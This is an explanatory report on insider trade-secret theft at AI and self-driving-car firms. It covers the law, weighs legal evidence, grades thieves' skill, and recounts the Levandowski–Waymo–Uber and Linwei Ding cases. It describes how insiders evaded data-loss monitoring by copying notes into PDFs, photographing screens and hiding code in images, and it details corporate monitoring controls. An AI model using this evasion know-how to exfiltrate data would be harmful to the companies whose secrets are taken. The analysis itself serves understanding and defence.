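# Trade-secret theft at AI and autonomous-vehicle companies: how it was done, how much skill it took and how it was detected

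## What counts as trade-secret theft, and how the skill behind it can be judged

Trade-secret theft is the taking, copying or use of a business's confidential information by someone with no right to it. At companies that build artificial intelligence or self-driving cars, the information is usually source code, chip designs, sensor schematics or details of how engineers train a model. The accused are mostly insiders, people whose jobs give or recently gave them authorised access to the material. The best-known cases involve Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project and later joined Uber; Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was setting up a company in China; and Xuechen Li, an engineer whom xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued in 2025.

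Insider cases are harder to judge than hacking cases because an insider does not need to break in. An engineer may open a file for work one day and commit a crime by copying it the next, using the same laptop and password. Only the engineer's purpose has changed, and computer records do not show that directly.

### The two tests for a trade secret

Under U.S. federal law, any form of business, scientific, technical or engineering information can be a trade secret, including prototypes, procedures and code, however the owner stores it (U.S. Code, *§1839. Definitions*, 2021). To qualify, the information must have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

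Someone who buys a sensor, takes it apart and measures it has done nothing improper, because the statute expressly permits reverse engineering and independent discovery. A trade secret need not be part of a product. A record of failed training runs would probably pass the value test, because potential value counts and a rival who had the record could avoid repeating the failures.

Judges in California's federal courts can explain these tests to a jury with *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under it, a novel combination of facts can be a trade secret even if each fact is generally known. That matters in AI, where researchers publish many individual techniques and the valuable part is often how a company combines them. The issue also came up at Ding's trial, where the defence argued that much of the technology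 was already in Google's public patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

The same instruction protects people who change jobs. An employee's own skills, talents and abilities are not trade secrets, even if the employee developed them at the company's expense. But an engineer who memorises a secret specification has no more right to pass it on than one who copies the file. Skill must be very hard to separate from memorised information in practice, which is presumably one reason why the well-known cases involve files.

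Reasonable measures need not be perfect, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the secret never leaked. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li lists the kind of measures a company puts forward: security training, background checks, encrypted laptops, a written security policy, a confidentiality agreement on joining and a signed certificate on leaving. Most of these are promises and procedures. They may well satisfy a court, but a confidentiality agreement does not block a file transfer or record one. A company can therefore pass the legal test and still be easy to steal from, so a finding that its measures were reasonable is poor evidence that the thief was skilled.

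### Three legal routes

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court for misappropriation, the civil-law term for acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret by improper means. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, a court can forbid further use of the secret and award damages for the owner's loss, plus any gain to the defendant not already counted in that loss. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice that award. In extraordinary circumstances, it can order officers to seize the material before the defendant has heard of the case. It cannot keep an engineer out of a new job merely because of what the engineer knows. The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation or, with reasonable diligence, should have discovered it.

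Only the government can bring criminal charges. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison per charge. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or received the secret, intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and either intended to harm the owner or knew that the theft would. They don't have to prove that anyone used the secret. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence.

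Economic espionage is the heavier charge, carrying up to fifteen years in prison per count and a fine of up to $5 million. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage*, the defendant must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body that such a government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A private company does not meet that description just because it is in China.

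This point decided half of Ding's case. Prosecutors charged seven categories of secrets under both statutes, as Courthouse News reported, and in January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, but let the seven theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The state connection is the main difference between the two crimes. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* presents it as the only one, but § 1831 also does not require the defendant to intend to injure the owner.

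An owner can sue while prosecutors pursue the same person, and prosecutors can often add charges such as wire fraud or offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) notes. The maximum terms do not predict sentences very well. In a case outside AI, the U.S. Department of Justice reported that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of stealing missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months. The maximum for that count was 120 months.

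### What each kind of evidence establishes

Almost everything the public knows about these thefts comes from legal documents, which vary widely in how much they prove. A reader who treats a complaint like a verdict will believe many claims that nobody has proven.

The *Legal Terms Glossary* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas defines an allegation as a statement of what a party intends to prove. A civil complaint consists of allegations, drafted by lawyers who have an interest in making the theft look serious. An indictment is somewhat stronger, since a grand jury of up to 23 citizens has looked at the prosecutor's evidence and agreed that the person should face charges. But the grand jury does not decide guilt, and the defence normally has no chance to answer at that stage. An affidavit is sworn, but it is still only one witness's account.

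Admissions are better evidence, because people seldom confess to things that harm them without some reason. But an engineer who admits copying files has not admitted that the files were trade secrets or that anyone used them. It also matters who reports the admission. xAI stated in its complaint that Li had admitted the misappropriation in a handwritten document and in meetings, with a lawyer present. Until a court has the document or Li's testimony, xAI's account of the admission is still an allegation.

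A judge makes a preliminary finding when a decision is needed quickly, typically because the owner has asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps the situation unchanged until trial. The judge estimates who is likely to win on the evidence available so far. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that such findings rest on less formal procedures and less complete evidence than a trial, and do not bind the court later. It also warned against equating a likelihood of success with success. The finding still deserves more weight than a complaint, because a neutral judge has heard both sides. Many civil cases go no further because the parties settle, and a settlement usually leaves the disputed facts unresolved.

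A guilty plea establishes the crime the defendant pleads guilty to and any facts the defendant accepts in the plea agreement. It does not establish the charges that prosecutors drop in exchange, even when the defendant faced dozens of counts and pleaded guilty to only one.

A guilty verdict means that a jury found every element of the offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil trial, the owner has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, as FindLaw's *Terms of Criminal Law* explains. A criminal jury decides only whether the defendant is guilty on each count, so a detail from the prosecutor's opening speech may remain unproved after a conviction. A judge can also overturn a guilty verdict for insufficient evidence, as happened with Ding's espionage counts. The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* counts such a finding as an acquittal. Defendants can appeal too,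 as Ding was doing in October 2026, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Five steps and the records they leave

It helps to divide a theft into access, collection, transfer out, concealment and use, because each step leaves different records. A company may have excellent records of one step and none of another. The steps do not always happen in this order, and a person may hide the copying while still doing it.

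Access means being able to reach the material. Insiders normally have it through their job. Sometimes they have residual access, which still works after they leave, for instance because nobody closed an account. The main records of access are logs, which computers create automatically when someone logs in, opens a file or transfers one, and which staff can search later. Badge data records which pass opened which door and when. It can help place someone in a building, although it only shows that their badge was there.

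Collection means gathering the material in one place, for example by downloading a folder of designs or copying passages into a document. A file server's logs may record the name of every file the engineer opened and the minute it was opened. But collection is hard to distinguish from ordinary work, because engineers also download large numbers of files for good reasons and the logs don't record the reason. Photographing a screen is even harder to detect, because the log shows only that the document was opened.

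Transfer out, or exfiltration, is the moment when data leaves the systems its owner controls, whether to a personal account, a memory stick or a bag. Companies monitor this step with data loss prevention (DLP) software, which records or blocks transfers of company data to outside accounts and devices. DLP software follows rules about which files and destinations matter, so it can miss a transfer that falls outside those rules. If it is set to record transfers without blocking them, the data still leaves and the company has only a record of the transfer.

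Concealment covers anything the person does to prevent or delay discovery, such as renaming files, deleting a browsing history or lying to a manager. It doesn't have to involve technology. Some companies ask a departing employee for a deletion affidavit, a signed statement that the employee has destroyed all company data in their possession, and signing a false one is concealment. The most useful record of concealment is often a forensic image, an exact copy of a device or account that investigators can examine without altering the original. It may preserve remnants of deleted files or a list of drives once plugged in. Clearing the logs on a laptop doesn't affect the logs on the company's servers.

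Use comes afterwards, when someone builds a product from the material, shows it to investors or saves a year of research. Most of the evidence of use is at another company, perhaps in another country, and the owner may need a court order to see it. A prosecutor can win a theft conviction without proving use. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported, but the jury still convicted him of theft.

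A server may log a suspicious download within a second, but it may be a year before anyone reads the entry. The detection delay, the time between the first known copying and the owner's discovery of it, therefore depends less on whether logs exist than on what prompts someone to look at them.

### Grading the skill

Neither criminal statute mentions skill. Section 1832 lists sketching and photographing a secret alongside downloading it, with the same maximum sentence for every method. Courts therefore have little reason to rule on how much skill a method took. Readers have to judge that from the actions described in the documents, and a scale of four levels is enough to do so.

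| Level | What the step took | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary use of work tools | An engineer drags a folder of designs into a personal cloud account. |
| 1 | Simple evasion, which needs no training | An engineer renames the designs as holiday photographs before uploading them. |
| 2 | Specialist technique, known to experts but not to most office workers | An engineer hides source code inside the data of image files, so that DLP software registers only pictures. |
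| 3 | An original exploit or custom tool | An engineer finds an unknown flaw in the company's file server and writes a program that uses it to copy files closed to the engineer's own account. |

The grade measures the skill used in the act, not the person's overall ability. If someone capable of level 3 drags a folder into a cloud account, the transfer is still level 0. A step that the documents don't describe should be graded "unknown", because a 0 would mean that it took no special skill.

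Levels 0 and 1 are the hardest to tell apart, because the difference can depend on motive. Pasting text from one program into another is ordinary office work, but it is evasion if the person did it because they knew the monitoring software would not detect it. Often the only source for the claim that they knew is the prosecution or the former employer, and in those cases the grade should be given as "alleged level 1".

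A single grade for a whole theft would mislead, mainly because the people involved are so good at their jobs. A chip designer might pick out the forty files that matter from a store of a hundred thousand, email them to a private address, delete the emails and produce a competing chip two years later. Choosing the files and building the chip would each take a decade of training, but emailing the files would take none (level 0) and deleting the emails very little (level 1). An average would describe none of these steps, and people would be tempted to call the whole theft sophisticated because of the designer's reputation. The scale measures skill at getting material out and staying unnoticed. It fits the use of stolen material least well, because that mostly takes engineering.

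Separate grades are also more useful to a company trying to prevent the next theft. A fairly basic DLP rule could have caught a level 0 transfer, however skilled the person was. A level 3 intrusion at the access step means the server needs fixing, and monitoring departing employees' email would not have stopped it.

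## Downloading a design repository: Anthony Levandowski, Waymo and Uber

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and helped found its self-driving car project, which became the separate company Waymo in December 2016. He was running the team that designed the project's lidar sensors when he resigned in January 2016, according to the US Attorney's Office's *Indictment* (2019). In August 2016 Uber bought his start-up, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its own self-driving cars. Fortune (2020) reported that the price was in shares and was never paid out.

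Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Levandowski was not a defendant, and he refused to testify, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Waymo therefore had to reconstruct what he had done from computer records, some at Google and some on devices he owned or said he had destroyed. Prosecutors charged him in 2019, and he admitted some of what he had done in 2020.

### The lidar designs and the server that held them

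A lidar sensor sends out pulses of laser light and measures the reflections, which lets a car work out the size, shape and distance of nearby objects. Self-driving cars use lidar to build three-dimensional maps in advance and to detect pedestrians and other vehicles on the road. Companies could buy lidar off the shelf, but Google designed its own, and prosecutors said that in 2015 and 2016 these custom sensors were a key difference between Google and its competitors. Much of the work was in the circuit boards, and Waymo told the court that it had needed months of trial and error to settle one detail of how the laser diodes sat on the board.

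Google kept the drawings and schematics for these boards on a server running Subversion (SVN), a system that stores shared files and tracks engineers' changes to them. To get access, an engineer had to email the server's administrator for a username and password. According to Judge William Alsup's injunction order in Waymo's lawsuit, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017), the server also encrypted its traffic, checked users against a list that Google regularly audited, and worked only with a program called TortoiseSVN. Presentations and spreadsheets were on Google Drive, which employees opened with their Google login.

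These measures could keep strangers out, but they did not stop Levandowski, who was the head of lidar engineering. According to the injunction order, he searched Google's internal website on 3 December 2015 for "chauffeur svn login" and "chauffeur svn eee setup" (Project Chauffeur was the self-driving project's internal name). He presumably did not use the server much, since a regular user would not need to look up how to log in. Getting access took no special skill, so it is level 0 on the four-step scale.

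### From the server to a personal laptop

On 11 December Levandowski installed TortoiseSVN on his Google laptop and downloaded more than 14,000 files totalling 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from the lidar folders. On 14 December he attached a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. Judge Alsup made a preliminary finding that these facts were likely to be proved at trial. In his plea agreement, Levandowski later admitted downloading about 14,000 SVN files on 11 December and transferring them to his personal laptop on or about 14 December, according to the US Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*. The admissions that prosecutors announced do not include the wiping, so the support for it is still the judge's preliminary finding.

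He also admitted downloading at least 20 files from Google Drive while he worked at Google. The indictment dates these downloads to between October 2015 and January 2016 and lists seven of them. Two were presentations, one on Google's fibre laser design and one on an engineering problem with the lidar. Four were sets of instructions for calibrating, tuning and testing the sensors, which he downloaded on 4 January 2016. The seventh, which prosecutors dated to 11 January, was "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015", an internal document that tracked each team's goals.

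Levandowski resigned without notice on 27 January, according to both the indictment and the injunction order. Investigators hired by Uber and Otto gave 26 January as his last day.

Press accounts differ more on the dates. Courthouse News' *Waymo Wants Delay of Showdown With Uber* reports that Levandowski plugged in a card reader on the day of the SVN download. The Mercury News' *Hearing offers peek at what Uber stands to lose in Waymo trial* (2017) covers the same hearing but puts this three days later, which fits both the injunction order and the plea. Courthouse News' report from the trial says Waymo claimed that he downloaded the files in January 2016. He did take Drive files that month, so the report may have confused the two downloads.

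Levandowski needed no special skill to copy the files, so the copying is level 0. He used the standard program for the server, then a storage device, then the download button in Google Drive. He also reinstalled an operating system, which is level 1 if he did it to remove traces, as the timing suggests.

### Deleted files and shredded disks

In March 2016, while Uber was negotiating to buy Otto, lawyers for the two companies hired the digital forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to find out whether Levandowski and four colleagues had kept confidential Google information. The firm's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) is dated 5 August. Waymo did not get it until September 2017, after a federal appeals court rejected Levandowski's attempt to keep it secret.

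The report supplied evidence that Google could not have had. Google's records showed that Levandowski had downloaded files and that a storage device was then plugged into his work laptop, but not what he had copied onto the device. Stroz Friedberg examined Levandowski's own MacBook, where system logs indicated that about 24,000 files were in a desktop folder called "chauffeur-svn" on 14 December 2015 and in the trash the same day. The file names suggested source code and electronic designs for driverless cars. Courthouse News reported that Waymo's lawyers told the judge at the September 2017 hearing that all but seven of the 14,000 downloaded files were among the 24,000.

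Levandowski copied thousands of files to his own laptop and deleted them the same day, which is odd. Stroz Friedberg thought he might have been trying in good faith to get rid of Google's material before he left. Waymo's lawyer called the deletion "guilty knowledge" and an attempt to cover his tracks. Good faith doesn't explain why he copied the files to his own laptop when he could have left them on Google's.

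According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trade secret files could be stored anywhere, witnesses in Waymo-Uber trial say*, Waymo's forensic expert, Andy Crain, testified that Levandowski gathered the files into a single container file and copied it twice, once to a Drobo storage unit and once to an unidentified external device. If that is right, emptying the desktop folder did not get rid of the designs. But Stroz Friedberg found signs that Levandowski used his Drobo to back up the MacBook, so backup software may have made the Drobo copy without any decision on his part.

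Levandowski told Stroz Friedberg that, while searching his house in March 2016, he had found five disks in the Drobo that held Google source code, design files and laser files. On 11 March he told Uber executives about them. By his account, the executive Cameron Poetzscher told him to preserve the disks, while Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, wanted nothing to do with them and told him to "do what he needed to do". Uber said that Kalanick emphatically refused any such information, according to Fortune's *Uber Says It Never Told Levandowski to Take Waymo's Files* (2017). Levandowski said that he then took the disks to Shred Works, a shredding company in Oakland, watched the staff destroy them, paid in cash and got no receipt.

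Stroz Friedberg's investigators went to Shred Works in April to check Levandowski's account of the shredding. No employee recognised his photograph. The company kept a copy of the receipt for every job, but its manager could not find one that he had signed. The manager did find a receipt dated 14 March for the destruction of five disks, paid in cash, with an illegible signature. Levandowski may have been wrong about the date by three days, but nothing connects that receipt to him, and nobody confirmed his account.

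The contents of the disks are also unclear. Levandowski said he had last opened the material between November 2014 and January 2015, which would mean the disks did not hold the SVN files from December 2015. Crain's evidence suggests that they did, as does Stroz Friedberg's finding that a Drobo was connected to the MacBook as late as 8 March 2016. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018), Alsup wrote that the disks could easily have held the alleged trade secrets.

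Stroz Friedberg listed many other efforts to delete data. Between 22 December 2015 and 19 February 2016, someone using the MacBook erased three USB devices. On 9 February, about 20,000 more items went into the laptop's trash. On 1 March, Levandowski sent a text about remembering to delete messages every night. On 22 March, while at Stroz Friedberg's office for his interview, he tried to empty the laptop's trash, though the examiners found that it was already empty. The investigators said many of the deletions might have been attempts to comply with his duty not to keep Google's data, but that by March he knew an investigation was coming and should have left the devices alone. All of these steps are level 1 at most.

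### How Waymo found out

Google had a record of the SVN download from the day it happened, but nobody acted on it for about ten months. Sasha Zbrozek, the Waymo engineer who designed the server, testified that he did not know whether anyone monitored logins or downloads. He compared this to getting water from the fridge, which he said nobody monitors either, according to Courthouse News.

In the summer of 2016, the company began to investigate why employees were leaving so abruptly to join Levandowski. That July John Krafcik, who ran the project, emailed its head of human resources that two people were going to Otto and that he needed a plan. Uber's lawyers instead told the jury that Waymo was afraid of a competitor and searched the engineer's records for a reason to sue. In both accounts, the company started looking because of the departures, not because of an alert from the server.

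Gary Brown, a forensic security engineer at Google, found the download in the logs around October 2016, about ten months after it happened. Wiping the work laptop had not affected Google's own records. Brown explained in a sworn declaration that Google's logs can identify each device by its unique identifiers and record what it did. Waymo filed the declaration with its request for an injunction on 10 March 2017, and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Requests That Federal Judge Block Uber From Operating Its Self-Driving Tech* quotes the explanation.

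Brown's search also found that two other engineers had exported Drive documents before they joined Otto in July 2016. Sameer Kshirsagar had exported five and Radu Raduta three. Kshirsagar swore that he had exported his for his job at Waymo and had kept no copies. It was not possible to tell from the logs whether that was true.

Waymo made the second discovery by accident. On 13 December 2016 William Grossman, a Waymo employee, received an email that employees of Gorilla Circuits, a Waymo supplier, had meant for one another. Its subject line was "OTTO FILES", and it came with drawings of a circuit board for Uber. Waymo thought the board closely resembled the one in its own current lidar. Mark Harris's *Waymo vs. Uber* dates the email to December 2015, but this must be a mistake, because the court gives the 2016 date and Levandowski did not form Ottomotto, the main Otto company, until 15 January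 2016.

Waymo then looked for more evidence by asking Nevada's authorities for public records about Otto on 3 February 2017. Six days later it had a document in which Otto described an "in-house custom built 64-laser" lidar. It sued on 23 February. Uber argued that Waymo should have sued in October 2016, when it learned of the download. Alsup rejected this because Waymo had no evidence that anyone was using the files until the email arrived.

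Brown found Levandowski's download in a log review about two months before the stray email, although the email is often credited with exposing the theft. Waymo said that it learned of Uber's involvement from the email, which gave it a reason to think that the designs had reached a product.

Google may also have missed a warning years before it examined the logs. In 2012, according to the indictment, Levandowski helped to form a lidar company called Odin Wave without telling Google. Harris reported that Waymo's lawyer said in a 2017 deposition that a supplier had called Google in 2013 because Odin Wave had ordered parts similar to Google's. Levandowski refused to answer questions about this, so it remains an allegation.

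### Did Levandowski choose the 14,000 files?

Almost every account of the case mentions the 14,000 files that Levandowski downloaded. Uber's lawyer, Arturo Gonzalez, argued at the September 2017 hearing that Levandowski had not gone through Google's designs and taken whatever looked valuable, as that number suggests. Gonzalez said that SVN copies the whole repository to an engineer's computer when the engineer first logs in, so Levandowski might have downloaded everything by accident.

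The technical claim seems to be correct, since Courthouse News reported that both sides described the server this way. Zbrozek told Waymo's lawyers during their investigation that every hardware engineer did full downloads and that this download did not "ring the alarm bells for me". He also called the files "low value" and said that Waymo had considered storing them on another company's server. At trial he retreated from that assessment and testified that the server held all the electronics needed for a self-driving car.

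Alsup doubted that the download was an accident. He asked how the head of the team could suddenly "become a Dumbo" who did not know how to use the system, and why Levandowski did not come to court and say so if it was innocent. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Levandowski had looked up how to log in a week earlier, and someone new to a system could well be surprised by how much it downloads. A person facing a criminal investigation also has good reason to keep quiet, whether or not they are guilty.

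Levandowski's actions after the SVN download are stronger evidence that it was not a mistake. He admitted moving files from his work laptop to a personal one three days later, which SVN does not do, and the work laptop was then wiped. An engineer who had downloaded a repository by mistake could simply have deleted it. The Google Drive downloads are even harder to explain as an accident, because the explanation about SVN does not apply to them. He chose to download the instructions for calibrating a long-range lidar and for tuning its laser, both on the same day, three weeks before he resigned.

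Uber gave two explanations for the downloads, which did not help its case. In June 2017 it said it believed Levandowski had taken the files to make sure he received an expected $120 million bonus from Waymo. Fortune noted that Uber did not explain how the files would have helped with that. By September its lawyers were suggesting that he had not meant to download them.

So the defence answers the argument based on the number of files, but it doesn't explain the whole episode. The figure of 14,000 reflects the size of the repository and is poor evidence of what Levandowski wanted or how many trade secrets he took. Prosecutors seem to have taken a similar view, at least in drafting the charges. They charged him over 26 of the SVN files, about one in 540, all of them designs or simulations for lidar electronics. No court settled the point, because Waymo's lawsuit ended early and prosecutors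 later dropped all 26 counts.

### Whether Uber used the files

Alsup signed the injunction order on 11 May 2017, and the public version appeared four days later. He found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken the files, and he concluded that Uber knew or should have known this when it hired him. He also wrote that some of Waymo's information had "seeped into" Uber's work, relying on two details of Fuji, the lidar Uber was developing, that matched Waymo's design exactly. An Uber engineer testified that one of the matching values was not very important in Waymo's design and had just been easy to type, but Alsup did not find this credible.

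Alsup's language was strong, but he held only that Waymo had raised "serious questions" about the merits, which is a lower standard than showing that it would probably win. He also harshly criticized parts of Waymo's case, dismissing the first of its 121 claimed trade secrets as "Optics 101". Waymo's expert had predicted from the Gorilla Circuits drawings and the Nevada document that Uber's lidar used a single lens both to send and to receive light, but the court found that Uber's Fuji lidar did not.

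The order reflected these doubts. Uber had to do everything in its power to get the files returned by 31 May, keep Levandowski away from lidar work and account for everyone who had seen the material. It could keep developing its sensors, including the two disputed details. Fortune's *Uber Must Return Stolen Waymo Files* (2017) reported that Alsup also referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Uber fired Levandowski later in May, citing, among other reasons, his refusal to hand over two personal laptops he had used for work.

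Uber's main defense was that nobody had ever found the files at the company. Waymo inspected Uber's premises and designs about a dozen times without finding any of them. Stroz Friedberg also found no evidence that Levandowski had transferred Google's data to Otto or anyone else, and Uber said the firm's report exonerated it.

How much that shows depends on where people looked. Stroz Friedberg wrote that it had analysed connections to removable drives to see whether Google's data had moved. But Melanie Maugeri, who managed its digital forensics, testified that nobody had instructed her to investigate transfers to external drives, that she had examined only the equipment Levandowski handed over, and that the schedule left no time for more. Stroz Friedberg never obtained some drives, including one named NEWCO, which was also the code name for the Otto deal. Crain could neither prove nor rule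 out that it held the 14,000 files. Nobody from Uber or Waymo got to inspect the two personal laptops either. Bill Gurley, an Uber director at the time, testified that he voted for the deal without reading the report because he had been told that it had "come back clean". Uber's board approved the purchase in April 2016, almost four months before Stroz Friedberg finished.

Uber's conduct in the lawsuit added to the gaps in the evidence. It waited until June 2017 to reveal that Levandowski had told its executives about the five disks, and Alsup ruled in January 2018 that the delay had violated a court order. Hundreds of text messages between Levandowski, Kalanick and two others were missing. Alsup decided to let the jury hear about much of this because it might explain why Waymo had so little direct evidence. But he also suspected that Waymo was dwelling on Uber's misconduct because it could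 not prove its case. By then Waymo had cut its claims to eight trade secrets, and Alsup still added "if he in fact did so" when he wrote about Levandowski passing secrets to Uber.

The trial opened on 5 February 2018 and the companies settled on 9 February, so no jury or court decided at trial whether Uber had used Waymo's files. Uber paid more than $244 million, according to TechYes' *Anthony levandowski pleads guilty google waymo uber trade secret theft lawsuit*, a copy of an article from The Verge. ITPro's *Ex-Google engineer to plead guilty for stealing driverless car technology* adds that Uber paid in shares and revised its software. Waymo had been asking for $2.6 billion for just one of its secrets. The size of the payment suggests that Uber saw a real risk of losing, though companies also pay to end embarrassing trials.

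### The plea, the sentence and the pardon

On 15 August 2019 a grand jury charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, 26 for SVN files and seven for files from Google Drive. On 19 March 2020 he agreed to plead guilty to one count, and prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32.

The count Levandowski pleaded guilty to concerned a weekly updates document from Google Drive, which detailed the project's progress but contained no circuit designs. He admitted that the document was a trade secret, that he had downloaded it intending to benefit himself and Uber, and that he had opened it after resigning. Stroz Friedberg had already found that the file was last accessed on 24 February 2016. It gave 1 January as the date the file was created on his laptop, but 11 January is more likely, because the indictment dates the download to that day and the injunction order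 also records an export from Google Drive then. He agreed that the loss could reasonably be estimated at up to $1.5 million.

Levandowski's guilty plea is the firmest evidence in either case, but it establishes that he stole only one document. He also admitted copying the SVN files to his own laptop, but not that any of them was a trade secret. The admissions that prosecutors announced include that he intended to benefit Uber, but not that he gave Uber the document.

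Prosecutors had agreed to recommend no more than 30 months in prison, according to The Star's *Former Uber self-driving head Levandowski agrees to plea deal over Google secrets* (2020). Levandowski asked the judge, again Alsup, to sentence him only for the document he had admitted stealing and to ignore what he called a "sinister narrative" about secrets worth billions. Prosecutors presented the SVN download to the judge anyway. On 4 August 2020 Alsup sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, according to the US Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and "massive in scale". He was presumably referring to the 14,000 files, although Uber's lawyers had done more to explain their number than any other part of the case.

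Alsup delayed the start of Levandowski's prison sentence because of the pandemic. President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had begun serving it.

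## Getting round Google's monitoring: notes turned into PDFs, and photographs of screens

Google's logs recorded Levandowski's download of its lidar designs in 2015, but nobody found it for ten months. By 2022, according to prosecutors, Google had automated tools and human analysts looking for suspicious activity on its network. Two criminal cases involve people who got material out despite this monitoring, or are accused of doing so.

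Linwei Ding copied documents about AI chips into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account for almost a year. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali allegedly sent files to a messaging platform, and the couple allegedly photographed computer screens later. A grand jury indicted all three in February 2026.

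### What Google was monitoring

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced the original charges against Ding, gives the fullest public description of Google's controls. Prosecutors had a reason to list many of them, because they had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to keep its secrets.

Several of the controls only establish who is using the network. Google identified and authenticated every device before letting it connect, and employees needed a second proof of identity as well as a password to log in to their work accounts. These checks can stop a stranger with a stolen password, but they didn't stop Ding, because he used his own account on the laptop Google had given him.

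Other controls covered what employees did after logging in. Google's DLP system monitored and logged "certain data transfers" to and from the network, and the company logged file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. The indictment does not mention the system blocking any transfers, and the word "certain" suggests it did not cover them all.

Google also checked for conflicts in records of employees' locations. One database held the time and place of each badge scan, the IP address of each login and the two-factor authentication records. If an employee's badge opened an office door while their account connected from an IP address registered elsewhere, the system generated an "Impossible Location Signal" and notified the security team. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for anyone travelling to certain countries,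 including China, North Korea and Iran.

Google's remaining measures were guards, cameras, training and signed agreements. Ding signed an employment agreement in February 2019 that barred him from keeping confidential documents after he left and from taking on other work related to Google's business. He signed the code of conduct on his second day.

### The chips and the software that ran them

Ding worked on the software for Google's supercomputing data centres, where the company trains AI models such as Gemini and rents computing power to customers. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so the software that divides up the work and the connections between the chips matter as well as the chips.

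Google uses two main kinds of chip for this. It buys graphics processing units (GPUs) from another company and builds its own machines and networks around them. It also designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) specifically for neural-network calculations. Reuters reported that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips, and to make it less dependent on Nvidia.

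Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories:

| Category | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Internal specifications of the TPU's four main parts: the main processor, a part for sparse computation (calculations in which most of the numbers are zero), the connection to memory and the connection to other chips |
| 2 | Design and performance of TPU chips, machines and whole systems |
| 3 | Software that manages TPUs and divides work among them |
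| 4 | Design and performance of Google's GPU machines and systems |
| 5 | Software that lets GPUs communicate and divides work among them |
| 6 | A chip in Google's SmartNIC, a network card that takes networking work off a server's main processor |
| 7 | The SmartNIC's networking software |

The cluster management system sits above all this hardware and assigns tasks across a data centre. Prosecutors called it the data centre's "brain". The US Attorney's Office filed the original indictment in March 2024 with only four counts, one of which was about the design of this system. The system was also the closest match to what Ding later tried to sell, because his start-up proposed to build one of its own.

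### Through Apple Notes to a personal account

Ding uploaded files at intervals from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work MacBook, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors told the jury that he pasted in diagrams as well as text, according to Bloomberg Government. His lawyers argued about what the documents were worth and what he meant to do with them, but they do not seem to have disputed the copying.

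The indictment gives little explanation of why this worked, beyond stating that the method "helped DING evade immediate detection by Google." The monitoring software probably checked for Google's own files, and a PDF made from a note is a new file. The method probably prevented an alert, but the uploads were still logged, and Google eventually found them in the logs.

Ding's access was level 0 on the skill scale, because he needed these systems for his job. Uploading a PDF to a cloud account was also level 0. Going through Apple Notes first was level 1 if he did it to avoid the monitoring. He very probably did, since uploading the original documents would have been less work. Judge Vince Chhabria, who presided over the trial, later wrote that Ding had "surreptitiously uploaded" the secrets, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

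Some press reports say that Ding uploaded the PDFs straight to his personal computer. According to the government, they stayed in the cloud until December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. The difference became important after the trial, when the judge had to decide whether Ding had meant to help China's government.

### A second career in China

About three weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young company that planned to make software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. According to the indictment, the emails indicated that the chief executive had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, and from December he met investors on Rongshu's behalf.

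By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to a start-up programme run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm. He did not tell Google about either company.

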